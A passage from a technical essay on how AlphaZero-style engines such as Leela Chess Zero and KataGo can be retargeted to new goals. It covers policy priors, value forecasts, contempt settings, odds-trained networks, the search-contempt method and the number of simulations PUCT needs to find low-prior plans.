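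Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, discuss the same problem for an agent that learned to cross a small maze and is then placed in one where the gaps in the walls have moved. The destination is the same, but the network's policy and value outputs are now both wrong in places. They note that a search without the prior would still depend on the old value function, and would spread over so many moves that it could not look far ahead. They also describe an agent that bumps into a door that was open during training. Bumping carries no penalty, so only discounting, which slightly reduces later rewards, lowers the estimate. With a discount factor of 0.95, a path that begins with ten bumps would keep about 60% of its original value.

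The search also assumes an equally strong opponent with the exact opposite goal, because it picks the opponent's moves in the same way as its own. This assumption may be false under a new goal. If a Go program's new goal is to win by as many points as possible, its search will assume that the opponent fights for every point, while the real opponent may give up ten points to make a win safe. Some engines let the user adjust the opponent's assumed strength. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, has a setting called *contempt*, which scores positions as if the opponent were weaker or stronger than the engine. Changing only this setting makes the engine take more or fewer risks but leaves its goal the same.

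### New goals that the network's forecasts already cover

The easiest new goals are those whose value can be calculated from what the network already predicts. Must-win chess is one of them if the network predicts wins, draws and losses separately. Suppose the search is comparing two moves, and the network makes these predictions for the resulting positions.

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Ordinary score (draw = ½) | Must-win score (draw = 0) |
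|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Sharp move | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The quiet move ranks higher under ordinary scoring, and the sharp move ranks higher under must-win scoring. The network's weights are the same in both columns, and only the final sum differs. The new scoring also applies at every position the search evaluates, including those far from the end of the game.

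This would not work with the original AlphaZero. Its network outputs a single number between −1 and 1 for the expected result, as *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) explains. An output of 0.10 could mean 10% wins and 90% draws, or 55% wins and 45% losses. A player who must win has a 10% chance in the first case and a 55% chance in the second, but the output alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Lc0's developers replaced the single number with a win/draw/loss forecast in February 2019.

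Even separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss are forecasts that assume both sides keep playing for the old goal. The 70% chance of a draw after the quiet move includes games in which the stronger side accepts a repetition because it sees nothing better. A player who must win would decline the repetition and win some of those games. If such a player could turn a fraction *r* of the draws into wins after either move, the quiet move would be worth 0.20 + 0.70*r* and the sharp one 0.35 + 0.30*r*, so the quiet move would be better again once *r* exceeded 0.375. The search corrects for this inside the tree, where it chooses moves by the new scoring, but the forecasts at the leaves still assume that play beyond them follows the old goal.

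A Go forum thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, offers a little evidence that a player's forecasts depend on its own style. Someone writing as the developer of the Go program KataGo explains there that different training runs randomly produced slightly more aggressive or more conservative networks. These differences added up over a whole game, so the networks predicted somewhat different final scores. Those runs all had much the same goal, so a player with a new goal would presumably differ more from the old one.

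The prior may still be unsuited to the new goal even when the new value can be calculated. Suppose the new goal is to lose. The new value is the old one with its sign reversed, so it can be calculated even from AlphaZero's single number. But a strong player's prior assigns almost no probability to moves that throw the game away, so the search will be slow to consider the moves it now needs.

### KataGo's mixture of winning and points

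KataGo's network predicts more than the result of a game. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it by self-play, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, but added several outputs. The network predicts whether the game will end in a win, a loss or no result, the mean and spread of the final score difference, the probability of each possible score, and which player will own each point of the board at the end. Wu added these outputs mainly to speed up learning. A wrong forecast of who will own a corner shows where on the board something went wrong, which the loss of a game alone does not.

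KataGo also uses the score forecasts in its search. If *x* is the final score difference, the program maximises the expected value of

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c_{\text{score}}\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the second rewards points. The number *b* is the width of the board, 19 on a full-sized one, and *x*₀ is the score the network predicts at the start of the search. Measuring the score relative to *x*₀ keeps extra points valuable even when the program is far ahead. The arctangent flattens out, which keeps the program from taking big risks for large but unlikely gains. Wu set *c*score to 0.5 at first and to 0.4 after two days. At 0.4, finishing five points better than predicted adds about 0.066, as much as a gain of 3.3 percentage points in winning probability.

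Suppose KataGo expects to win by 10 points. A safe move wins 98% of the time with an average lead of 6, and a greedy move wins 90% of the time with an average lead of 14. If we ignore the spread of the scores, the safe move has a utility of 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91 and the greedy move has a utility of 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. The greedy move becomes better when *c*score rises above about 0.61.

Users can change such weights whenever they start the program. The sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lists them with their defaults.

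| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| winLossUtilityFactor | 1.0 | Weight of winning and losing |
| staticScoreUtilityFactor | 0.10 | Weight of points |
| dynamicScoreUtilityFactor | 0.30 | Weight of points, measured from a centre that moves with the expected score |
| drawEquivalentWinsForWhite | 0.5 | How many wins a draw is worth to White, from 0 to 1 |
| noResultUtilityForWhite | 0.0 | Value of a game without result, from −1 to 1 |
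| playoutDoublingAdvantage | 0.0 | Assumed strength compared with the opponent, from −3 to 3 |

Setting the first weight to zero would make KataGo play only for points, which its network can already forecast for every position. The two score weights add up to 0.40, the same as the weight in most of Wu's training run. KataGo's self-play games already used the mixed goal, so its prior learned from searches that counted both winning and points. A user who changes the weights slightly is therefore asking for play close to the moves the prior already favors. Removing the winning term would make the greedy move in the example clearly better, but the prior would still come from searches that mostly chose the safe one. Wu reports no experiment in which the weights used in play differ from those used in training.

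KataGo has another way to change its goal, and this one changes the prior as well. The second player in Go receives compensation points called komi, usually 7.5, so a higher komi means the first player has to win by more on the board. Most earlier programs of this type learned with one fixed komi, but KataGo's network receives the komi as an input, and Wu varied it from game to game, mostly by a point or so and occasionally by 10 or more. When a user changes the komi, the network recalculates both its move recommendations and its forecasts. It can do this because its training covered a range of goals, unlike AlphaZero's.

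### A new value function with the old prior

Often the new value can't be computed from the network's outputs, but a programmer can write an evaluation function by hand or train a new value network on recorded games rescored for the new goal. The old policy network stays in place because it is the hardest part to replace, or because it still rules out most of the hopeless moves.

As with A and B, the old prior determines how long the search takes to try a good move. A worse problem arises if the new function is accurate only in the sort of position that the old player used to reach. A value network trained on rescored games has learned from positions in which both sides were playing for the old goal. Searching with a new goal will lead to other positions, of which the network has seen few examples, and especially to those whose value it overestimates.

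Wu took precautions against a similar problem when training KataGo. In 5% of the games one side began with extra moves, and another 5% used deliberately unusual openings. In 2.5% of positions the program also branched off to try an alternative move, so that the network would learn how to answer moves that a full search might never play. Wu did this because people would use KataGo to analyse amateur games, which are full of positions that strong players would not reach. The same variety should make a network's forecasts more reliable under a new goal, though nobody seems to have measured this.

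### Goals the network never learned to predict

For AlphaZero, a win in 60 moves counted as much as a win in three. Tomašev and colleagues note that it would not play the fastest winning sequence for this reason. In a variant of chess that allows players to capture their own pieces, it occasionally took its own queen, mostly in positions that it was already winning.

Suppose the new goal is to win within the next 20 moves. AlphaZero's value estimate is near +1 in every won position, so it doesn't show which positions are close to mate. The prior is still useful for finding winning moves, but it can't separate quick wins from slow ones because it was trained on searches that did not favor speed. Changing how the search scores finished games would help only once the search can reach mate.

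One remedy is to train the network to make another prediction. Since April 2020, Lc0 has had an output that predicts the number of moves left in the game. With this output, a position's value under a goal that involves speed can be calculated from the network's forecasts, as it can in must-win chess. Which goals can be handled this way therefore depends on what the network predicts. KataGo predicts who will own each point on the Go board, so it can value a position by the chance of owning the centre point. AlphaGo Zero also plays Go, but it can't do this because it has no ownership output.

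Another remedy is to play each new position out to the end, as AlphaGo did with its rollouts, and apply the new scoring to the finished game. This works for any goal that depends only on how the game went, but it is slow. With 40 moves to go, 800 network evaluations are enough to finish only 20 games. Both sides also still follow the old policy in those games.

### How DeepMind handled changed rules in chess

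Another option is to train a new system from scratch for each related goal. In DeepMind's study of chess variants, Tomašev and colleagues did this with AlphaZero for nine rule changes, such as banning castling or letting pawns move sideways, using the same settings and a million training steps each time. They chose AlphaZero because it needs no prior knowledge of a game, which let them explore different rules quickly. Their description of the training doesn't mention any attempt to start from the network for ordinary chess, so their choice to train from scratch is not evidence that reusing that network would have failed.

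Most of the nine variants change which moves are legal, but one changes only the goal. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move has no legal move and is not in check. In the variant, the player who forces stalemate wins. Tomašev and colleagues compared the priors of the separately trained networks by taking opening sequences from one network and calculating how probable they were under the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from ordinary chess was 2.50 for the stalemate variant, which means that a typical opening from the variant was about 12 times less likely under the ordinary prior than under the variant's own. For the variant in which pawns can move only one square at a time, the divergence was 20.28, or a factor of more than 600 million. Two training runs for the same game would also differ somewhat, so part of the 2.50 may not come from the stalemate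 rule.

An ordinary prior would thus serve well in the opening of the stalemate variant. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who analysed the games for the study, found that the rule mostly affects the evaluation of certain endgames. A king and pawn against a lone king is often a draw only because of stalemate, and under the new rule the side with the pawn wins. If someone ran the ordinary network and changed only the scoring of stalemate, the search would find a stalemate that was a few moves away. The old prior shouldn't interfere much, because under the old rules all reasonable moves in such an ending draw. Wu observes that when moves have equal values, the search distributes its visits roughly in proportion to the prior, so training on these positions would do little to push any move's prior towards zero. The old value network would be more of an obstacle. Thirty moves earlier,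 it would still evaluate the ending as a draw, so the program would not aim for it.

The variant with slow pawns is less hopeless than you would expect from its divergence, at least on the first move. Its network gives four quiet pawn moves a combined probability of 60%, while the ordinary network gives them 13%, or about 3% each. By the short formula for the first-visit threshold, the search would first visit a move with a 3% probability after about 150 simulations.

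Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested reuse directly in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* by moving trained networks between board games that differed in board size, pieces or victory conditions. They tested the networks with and without further training, and report several cases in which a network was useful in its new game without further training. Because they transferred the policy and value outputs together, we can't tell which output was responsible for a success. They designed their method as if the two games were the same game in a different notation, because they saw no other general way to define a correct transfer.

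### When retargeting should work

Retargeting is likely to work if the old prior gives reasonable weight to the moves the new goal requires, the new values are accurate in the positions those moves lead to, and the search budget exceeds the first-visit threshold.

Running more simulations can make up for a poor prior. The number needed rises with the square of 1/*p* and also depends on the program. KataGo starts an untried move at most 0.2 below the average value of the position, on a scale from −1 to +1. With Wu's constants, it would try a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 510 simulations, instead of 1,793 in the earlier example. With a prior of 0.001, it would need about 35,000. Unlike the figures in the A/B example, these hardly change when the old favourite turns out badly under the new goal, because the starting value of an untried move moves with the position's average value.

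Extra simulations help much less with inaccurate values. Tamassia and Böhmer point out that enough simulations would correct both of the network's outputs. This is realistic in a 64-square maze, where the search can reach the destination. In the middle of a chess game, the search has to rely on the value estimates, and if they favour the wrong positions for the new goal, a longer search will mostly lead to those positions more reliably.

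Must-win chess with a win/draw/loss network seems a favourable case, because the new values can be calculated from the network's forecasts and most of the moves needed to win are ones any strong player would consider. Even so, Lc0's developers warn that their contempt adjustments do not change the policy, and they advise users to search at least 10,000 nodes. With the constants from the A/B example, a 10,000-node search would try moves with priors down to about 0.4%, compared with 1.5% for an 800-node search.

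## Chess engines searched for a different goal: Leela Chess Zero

Since 2020, the volunteers who develop Lc0 have tried several times to make the engine play for something other than the best result against an equal opponent. They first changed only the scoring, then trained new networks, and finally changed the search. These attempts amount to a natural experiment on retargeting, but the developers often changed several things at once, and most of the results come from their own blog posts and forum messages.

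| Change | Policy prior | Value estimate | How the search picks the opponent's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw score (2020) | Unchanged | Draws get a different value | PUCT |
| Contempt (2023) | Unchanged | Forecasts rescaled for a rating gap | PUCT |
| Odds networks (2024) | Retrained | Retrained | PUCT, with retrained priors |
| Search-contempt (2025) | Retrained | Retrained | PUCT up to a limit, then in fixed proportions |

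### A different score for draws

In March 2020 the developers added a *draw score* setting, which determines how much a draw is worth in the search. One purpose was to let the engine play Armageddon games, in which a draw counts as a win for Black, so White has to win. As in the earlier must-win example, the setting changed only how the search weights the network's forecasts.

The setting did not work as well as Lc0's developers had hoped. They later wrote that it had no big effect on which openings the engine chose, but they gave no figures.

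The unchanged prior may be one reason. Another is that strong engines draw most of their games whatever the opening, so rescoring draws changes little. Suppose the network predicts 22% wins, 58% draws and 20% losses after the usual opening move, and 24%, 52% and 24% after a sharper one. The moves are worth 0.51 and 0.50 under ordinary scoring, but 0.22 and 0.24 if only wins count. The sharper move is now better by only 0.02, and the A/B example showed that search takes far longer to overrule a low prior when the gain is small. The small gain therefore makes the unchanged prior matter more, and the developers' remark isn't enough to tell which of the two had the larger effect.

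The developers also did a test run, T71.5, that played only Armageddon games. A network trained for this goal could be compared with one that just had its draws rescored, but they report only that Armageddon play suffered because White is too unlikely to win from the starting position when strong modern engines play each other. Retraining the prior would not fix this, because the problem is with the game.

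### Contempt rescales the forecast

Contempt, added in version 0.30 in July 2023, changes the forecasts themselves. The network learned to predict the results of games between equally strong players. With contempt, the user enters one player's rating and the rating difference, and the program converts every forecast into one for that pairing. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* describes this as an Elo-based transformation of the value output. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler compares it to telling the engine that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for openings with the best winning chances against such a player.

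A simple model shows how a rescaling of this kind works. Suppose the outcome of a game is a random number centred on μ with spread *s*. White wins if the number is above 1, loses if it is below −1, and otherwise draws. With a logistic distribution, the probabilities of a win and a loss are

$$W = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1-\mu)/s}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1+\mu)/s}}$$

Given the network's *W* and *L*, one can solve for μ, which measures who stands better, and *s*, which measures how uncertain the result is. White has a 50% chance of winning at μ = 1, which matches the meaning of +1.00 on the evaluation scale that Lc0 adopted in the same release.

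To account for a weaker opponent, the model moves μ in the stronger player's favour. The shift should be larger in complicated positions, where a weaker player has more chances to make mistakes. The example below uses a shift of 0.5*s*², which is illustrative and not an Lc0 setting.

| Position | Win / draw / loss against an equal | Score | Win / draw / loss against a weaker player | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
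| Quiet | 10% / 80% / 10% | 0.50 | 12% / 80% / 8% | 0.52 |
| Sharp | 30% / 40% / 30% | 0.50 | 44% / 37% / 19% | 0.62 |

The two positions are worth the same between equal players, but the sharp one is worth 0.10 more against a weaker player, so the search favours it. Changing the draw score in the opening example above shifted the comparison by much less.

Lc0 can also widen the spread to simulate less accurate players, or narrow it to simulate more accurate ones. According to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt*, the same rating difference has less effect when the simulated players are stronger. The model reproduces this because a narrower spread gives a smaller shift. For must-win games, the developers now suggest combining contempt and realistic ratings with a draw score of −1.

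Contempt changed the openings Lc0 played. Sadler made a series of videos on the unusual attacking lines it produced against well-known defences such as the Caro-Kann and the Najdorf. The effect was stronger than he intended because version 0.30 converted ratings badly. He had entered ratings of 2700 and 2300 and set the effect to half strength, but under the corrected conversion, those settings corresponded roughly to a 2300 player against a 1950 player at full strength.

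Contempt does not weaken the search, which still finds tactics far beyond the simulated players' level. It also leaves the priors unchanged, so the developers advise searching at least 10,000 nodes to get lines that "aren't just the usual main lines from Leela's policy output". They didn't publish a comparison of different node counts, so 10,000 is practical guidance rather than a measured threshold, and the number of nodes needed before the search first visits a move would in any case differ from move to move. Searching that many nodes takes little time, since the first public bot with contempt searched about 25,000 nodes per second on a laptop graphics card.

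### Games without a knight, rook or queen

That bot played odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. The goal is still to win, but the usual assumption that the opponent will play perfectly makes the search almost useless. If Lc0 is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so the search has little basis for choosing one over another. To win, the engine has to find moves that are hard for a human to answer.

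The bot, LeelaKnightOdds, began playing on the chess website Lichess in November 2023 with an ordinary network. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* lists simulated ratings of 3300 for the engine and 2800 for the human. After more than 1,800 games, the project's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated the bot's performance in rapid games at about 2630 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Few grandmasters have a rating that high. An ordinary prior with rescaled values was therefore enough for the bot to compete with strong players after giving up a knight.

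It coped much less well with larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that play deteriorated quickly as the developers removed more pieces, especially bishops. The network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there, and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence caused. Early estimates of its rapid rating on Lichess's scale were about 2800 at knight odds and 1800 at queen odds, a difference of 1,000 points. Some of that drop comes from the extra missing material. With a network trained for odds, the developers later estimated that one point of material was worth about 70 rating points, so the six-point difference between a queen and a knight would be worth only about 420. The two estimates used different methods and time controls, but they are consistent with the developers' judgement that the odds-trained network helped most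 at large handicaps.

The first such network was fine-tuned from an ordinary one. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes its training games as knight-odds games between Lc0 with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human players. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers, wrote in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the various odds networks used only 100,000 to 500,000 games each because they started from an existing strong network. Training from scratch would have taken millions. Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, added that the engine and the human imitator never switch colours during training. The network therefore learns to give odds with one colour and to play like a human with the other.

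Marcogio9 reports an unofficial match on Lichess between the specialised network and the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and the engine gave knight odds. The engine won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. In three official matches against grandmasters at the same odds and time control, Komodo Dragon had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10. The specialised network also needed fewer nodes to find reasonable moves and no longer depended on contempt.

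By 2026 the bots could give much larger odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for the first titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive blitz games in which the engine starts without its queen and the human without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, outscored the bot, by 20 to 14. The next best result was a 25 to 32 loss. The bot performed at about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale, even though it used a network trained for rook odds rather than for this handicap.

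A network trained for one handicap can therefore be useful at another, but some networks transfer better than others. Until July 2025, the developers used a queen-odds network for most combinations of several missing pieces. They then replaced it with a network trained for rook odds. Kaufman, in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, puts the gain at about 100 Elo points against bots that imitate humans. The replacement was no better than the existing rook-odds network at rook odds.

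### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning changed the network's value estimates as well as its prior, so the engine's improvement may not be due to the new prior alone. An ordinary network rates the starting position without a queen as almost certainly lost, while the specialised queen-odds network rates it as even because it was trained against opponents weak enough to offset the missing queen.

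The new value estimates visibly affect play. In November 2025, 17 players at a chess club in Jerusalem, with an average rating of 2166 over the games, played the bot at rook odds with 90 minutes each. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the bot won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. If the opening went well for the human, the engine often allowed an early draw by repetition. The search compares the value of a draw with the estimated value of continuing. The network had learned to expect an even score at the start, so once the engine's position had become worse, a draw had the higher value. Weaker players tended to accept these draws, although the engine would often have done better to play on against them.

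The smaller node requirement also has two possible causes. The prior may already favour moves that set problems for a human, so the search reaches them sooner, or the value estimates may already reflect how difficult a position is, so the search doesn't have to look far ahead to discover this. Someone could separate these causes by testing the odds network's priors with the ordinary network's values and contempt, and then testing the reverse combination. The developers were trying to build a strong bot and compared only complete networks.

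### When more search made the engine worse

A chess engine usually plays better the longer it searches, but at queen odds Lc0 improved only up to a point and then got worse, even with the specialised network. Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher, measured this decline and proposed a remedy in the preprint *Search-contempt* (2025). The table shows the share of queen-odds games won against a fixed opponent.

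| Nodes per move | Ordinary PUCT | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Joshi gives neither the number of games nor error bars, and does not identify the opponent. The fall from 35% to 25% under PUCT could plausibly be chance if there were 100 games at each setting, but not if there were 1,000. However, the developers had noticed the same effect in practice, and limited the bots to about 800 nodes per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Kaufman (2025) explained in a forum post, *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, that they set these limits because with more search the engine found too many good moves for the player receiving the odds. The limit was lowest at queen odds, where a fair opponent is weakest.

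For example, suppose the engine can set a trap or play a quiet move. The quiet move is worth 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1. After the trap, the opponent has a natural reply that leaves the engine with 0.60 and a hidden refutation that leaves it with 0.05. The network, trained on human-like play, gives the natural reply a prior of 0.90 and the refutation 0.10. As before, *c* is 1.25 and untried moves start at zero.

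PUCT also picks the opponent's replies, so the search sends the first 25 simulations after the trap to the natural reply, then tries the refutation and finds that it is much better for the opponent. Nearly all later simulations go to the refutation. The trap's average value falls to 0.20 after about 92 simulations and to about 0.07 after 2,000, so a long search chooses the quiet move. But if the human would miss the refutation in four games out of five, the trap is worth 0.49 against that human, and the longer search has made the engine choose the worse move.

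The prior here is a reasonable forecast of what a human will play, and the search gradually replaces it with the reply of an opponent as strong as the engine. This is the reverse of the A/B example, where too little search left in place a prior that no longer suited the goal.

### Freezing the opponent's replies

Joshi's method, *search-contempt*, stops this replacement at a chosen point. The search uses PUCT as usual for the engine's own moves. For the opponent, it also uses PUCT until a position has received a set number of visits *L*. From then on, it draws the opponent's reply at random in the proportions recorded at that moment:

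$$\Pr(a) = \frac{N_L(a)}{L}$$

*N*<sub>*L*</sub>(*a*) is the number of visits that reply *a* had when the position reached the limit. Later simulations can improve the engine's answer to each reply, but they can't change how often the opponent plays that reply. If *L* is infinite, the method is ordinary PUCT.

In the notes to *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, a program he published under the username amjshl, Joshi suggests a limit of 28 visits for queen odds. In the trap example, 25 of the first 28 visits go to the natural reply and 3 to the refutation, so after that the simulated opponent chooses the refutation 11% of the time. The trap's value stays at about 0.54 however long the search continues, and the engine plays it.

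With this change, the share of games won in Joshi's test rises throughout, to 81.73% at 20,000 nodes, instead of peaking at 800. If we treat the percentages as match scores, search-contempt gained about 160 Elo points over PUCT at 800 nodes and about 450 at 20,000. The developers added it to the public bots on 27 February 2025. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points against humans online.

The odds-trained prior may well account for part of this success. The limit is so low that the visits have little time to depart from the prior, which is useful here because the aim is to keep it. In the example, a reply with a prior below about 9% would get no visits before the limit and would never occur in the rest of the search. (Lc0's constants are different, so its cut-off will be too.) The prior therefore largely determines how the simulated opponent plays, and the specialised networks learned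 it from games by human imitators.

Joshi's table compares different searches and node counts but not different networks, so it cannot show how much depends on that prior. An ordinary network might also gain from search-contempt, since a strong player who examines only 28 nodes will miss some refutations. Or the method might need value estimates trained for odds to recognise which complications are promising. It would help to test the ordinary network at the same three node counts, and to run another test that replaces only the priors for the opponent's replies.

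Search-contempt still uses PUCT for the engine's own moves, so a 20,000-node search can override the odds-trained prior on those moves as easily as before. Yet the table shows that the engine gets stronger. The decline under ordinary search therefore probably came from the simulated opponent's replies, not from the search overriding useful recommendations for the engine's moves.

Later large gains at rook odds also came from changes to the search, including a rule that lets the engine examine more nodes once its position is no longer objectively lost. In December 2025, Leela Chess Zero was still using a year-old network for that handicap because nobody had trained a better one.

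### The cost of assuming a weak opponent

An engine that underestimates its opponent sometimes sets a trap that the opponent sees at once. Joshi gives an example from a self-play game of ordinary chess with a limit of only 5. In a level position, PUCT chose a sound rook move. Search-contempt advanced a pawn instead, because the network evaluated the resulting position at 0.004 on the scale from −1 to +1. The true value was about −0.82, close to a certain loss.

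Users of the queen-odds bot noticed similar errors. One complained of one-move blunders, sometimes straight out of the opening. Kaufman (2025) replied in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that the blunders were probably due to the limit on the opponent's nodes, then 40. He gave this as the estimated level of a fair opponent at queen odds, and said the engine has to assume rather weak play to win from such a position. A higher limit should prevent some of the blunders, but it would also make the engine abandon traps that work.

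In Kaufman's thread in December 2025, Mcgowan described a compromise. The search now divides its nodes between ordinary PUCT, which catches most of the blunders, and sampling from the frozen replies, with the share of sampling growing as the search continues. This works better, but "the search eventually refutes itself" and the engine still stops trying for tricks. A likely reason is that the ordinary simulations still find the opponent's best replies, and their results enter the same averages as those from sampling.

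Mcgowan suggested borrowing a method that researchers had used to attack KataGo. At each of the opponent's positions, a network that imitates humans would run a separate search without access to the main search's results. The engine could then search its own moves to any depth without making the simulated human stronger, but every opponent reply in the tree would require another search.

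## Why plans of several unfamiliar moves are hardest to find

In the example with moves A and B, trying B once was enough to show its value, but many good moves take longer to evaluate. A chess player may give up a pawn for an attack that arrives several moves later, and the sacrifice looks like a mistake until someone has examined the attack. An AlphaZero-style search uses the policy prior at every position in the tree. If training on the old goal left the sacrifice and the attacking moves after it with low priors, the search has to overcome a low prior several times along the same line, and the numbers of simulations needed at each of those moves at least multiply together.

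### Two unfamiliar moves in a row

Suppose the root again has two moves, A with a prior of 0.99 and B with a prior of 0.01. After B, the opponent has only one legal reply, which leads to a position with two moves, C with a prior of 0.99 and D with a prior of 0.01. Under the new goal, A and C are worth 0.5 and D is worth 0.9. As before, *c* is 1.25 and untried moves start with a value of 0.

C and D are now in the situation that A and B were in earlier, so the search first tries D after about 1,800 visits to their position. All these visits have to come through B, which until then returns 0.5 every time, just like A. When two moves have the same average value, PUCT sends each simulation to the one with the larger bonus, which keeps the bonuses nearly equal. They are equal when

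$$\frac{P(A)}{1+N(A)} = \frac{P(B)}{1+N(B)}$$

because *c* and √*N* are the same for both moves. The visits therefore divide in proportion to the priors, 99 to 1, and B gets its 1,800 visits after about 180,000 simulations at the root. As a check, both bonuses are then 0.0029. MuZero's growing constant cancels out of this comparison, so it helps only in the second position, and the total is still about 160,000.

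Once the search has tried D, all later simulations go through B, but the program still plays A until B has more visits, which happens at about 356,000 simulations. With these constants, a search of 10,000 nodes, the minimum that Lc0's developers recommend when using its contempt setting, would give B about 100 visits and never try D.

### When the first move looks slightly worse

Now let A be worth 0.6 and leave everything else as it was. B looks worse than A by 0.1 until the search finds D, and B's bonus has to make up the difference:

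$$\frac{1.25 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{N}}{1+N(B)} \approx 0.1$$

With *N*(*B*) at 1,793, √*N* has to be about 14,350, so the root needs about 206 million simulations. A's own bonus is below 0.0001 by then and makes no difference. In general, if a move with prior *p* looks worse than the favourite by Δ, and the position behind it needs *n* visits, the position in front of it needs about

$$N \approx \left(\frac{\Delta\,n}{c\,p}\right)^2$$

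The number of visits required at the deeper position is squared. With the exploration constant given by Schrittwieser and colleagues, which grows with the visit count, the total falls from 206 million visits to about 5.4 million. That is still more than 30 times as many as the search would need without the apparent loss.

The table extends the calculation to three unfamiliar moves, each with a prior of 0.01. In the last two columns, every move before the final one looks 0.1 worse than the favourite in its position.

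| Unfamiliar moves in the plan | No apparent loss | Apparent loss of 0.1, *c* fixed | Apparent loss of 0.1, *c* growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 180,000 | 206 million | 5.4 million |
| 3 | 18 million | 2.7 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^12 |

AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second in chess. At that speed, 180,000 simulations take a little over two seconds, 206 million take 43 minutes, and the longest search in the table would take about a million years. A program that has played B can start a new search from there and needs only 1,800 simulations to try D, but it has to choose B first.

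These figures assume that the network gives every move in the plan a low prior, but a plan may need only one such move. For example, a player who needs a win may only have to decline one repetition and then play ordinary strong moves, which already have high priors. If the new goal is to lose, however, the right move has a low prior at almost every turn. A new goal is therefore harder for the search when its plans require more low-prior moves in a row, and when those priors are lower.

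The search can get stuck in this way even with a uniform prior. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a chain of *D* steps, at each of which the player can stop and take a reward or continue. With 20 steps, stopping immediately gives 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but completing the chain gives 1. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) adapts the 2007 proof to AlphaZero's selection rule, with a prior of ½ for each choice, and shows the same squaring at every level, with 1/*D* as the apparent loss.

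For 20 steps and a bonus weight of 2 (the constant times the prior), their formula gives a minimum of 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77. (The paper gives 2^2048, apparently because its example uses a natural logarithm where the formula has one to base 2.) Examining the whole tree level by level would take about two million positions. The chain is a worst case designed to mislead the search, and Orseau and Munos point out that the bound does not hold for a program that never revisits finished lines. Still, it shows that an apparent loss at each step can greatly prolong the search, even without a stale prior. A stale prior prolongs it further by reducing the bonus that has to make up for the loss.

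### Why a plan stays undervalued after the search finds it

A move's average value includes every simulation that has passed through it, including those from before the search found the right continuation. Leaving out discounting and intermediate rewards, the recursive formula in Tamassia and Böhmer's maze study becomes

$$Q(x) = \frac{v(x) + \sum_a N(a)\,Q(a)}{N(x)}$$

where *v*(*x*) is the network's first estimate of position *x*, and the sum runs over the moves available there. Each continuation counts in proportion to its visits, and the old prior had a large part in distributing those visits.

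In the example where A is worth 0.6, the first visit to D raises B's average from 0.5 to only 0.5002, although B leads to a position worth 0.9. D needs about 600 visits before B's average passes A's, and about 12,500 before it reaches 0.85. If the budget runs out 300 simulations after the search finds D, B still trails A in both visits and average value, so the correction by Czech and colleagues, which raises the second move's share of the visits if it has the higher average, would not help.

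This error is larger for some moves than for others. If the old prior favors good continuations after A but poor ones after B, A's average will be close to its true value while B's is far too low. Coquelin and Munos identified the underlying problem in UCT, the older rule without a prior. UCT's bonus comes from a statistical bound for independent samples from a fixed distribution, but in a tree the samples depend on which leaves the search has chosen so far. The average plus the bonus may therefore be lower than the move's true value. The same happens with PUCT in the example, where B's score is 0.6 just before the search tries D, although its true value is 0.9.

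A search can avoid much of this delay by backing up values differently. RMCTS, the variant with a fixed tree, weights continuations by the regularised optimal policy instead of by their visits. In the position with C and D after 1,800 visits, that policy would put about 93% of the weight on D as soon as D returned 0.9, raising B's value to 0.87. But a single wrong evaluation of D would raise B's value just as much, whereas one outlier hardly changes a plain average.

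### What a plan costs when search follows probabilities

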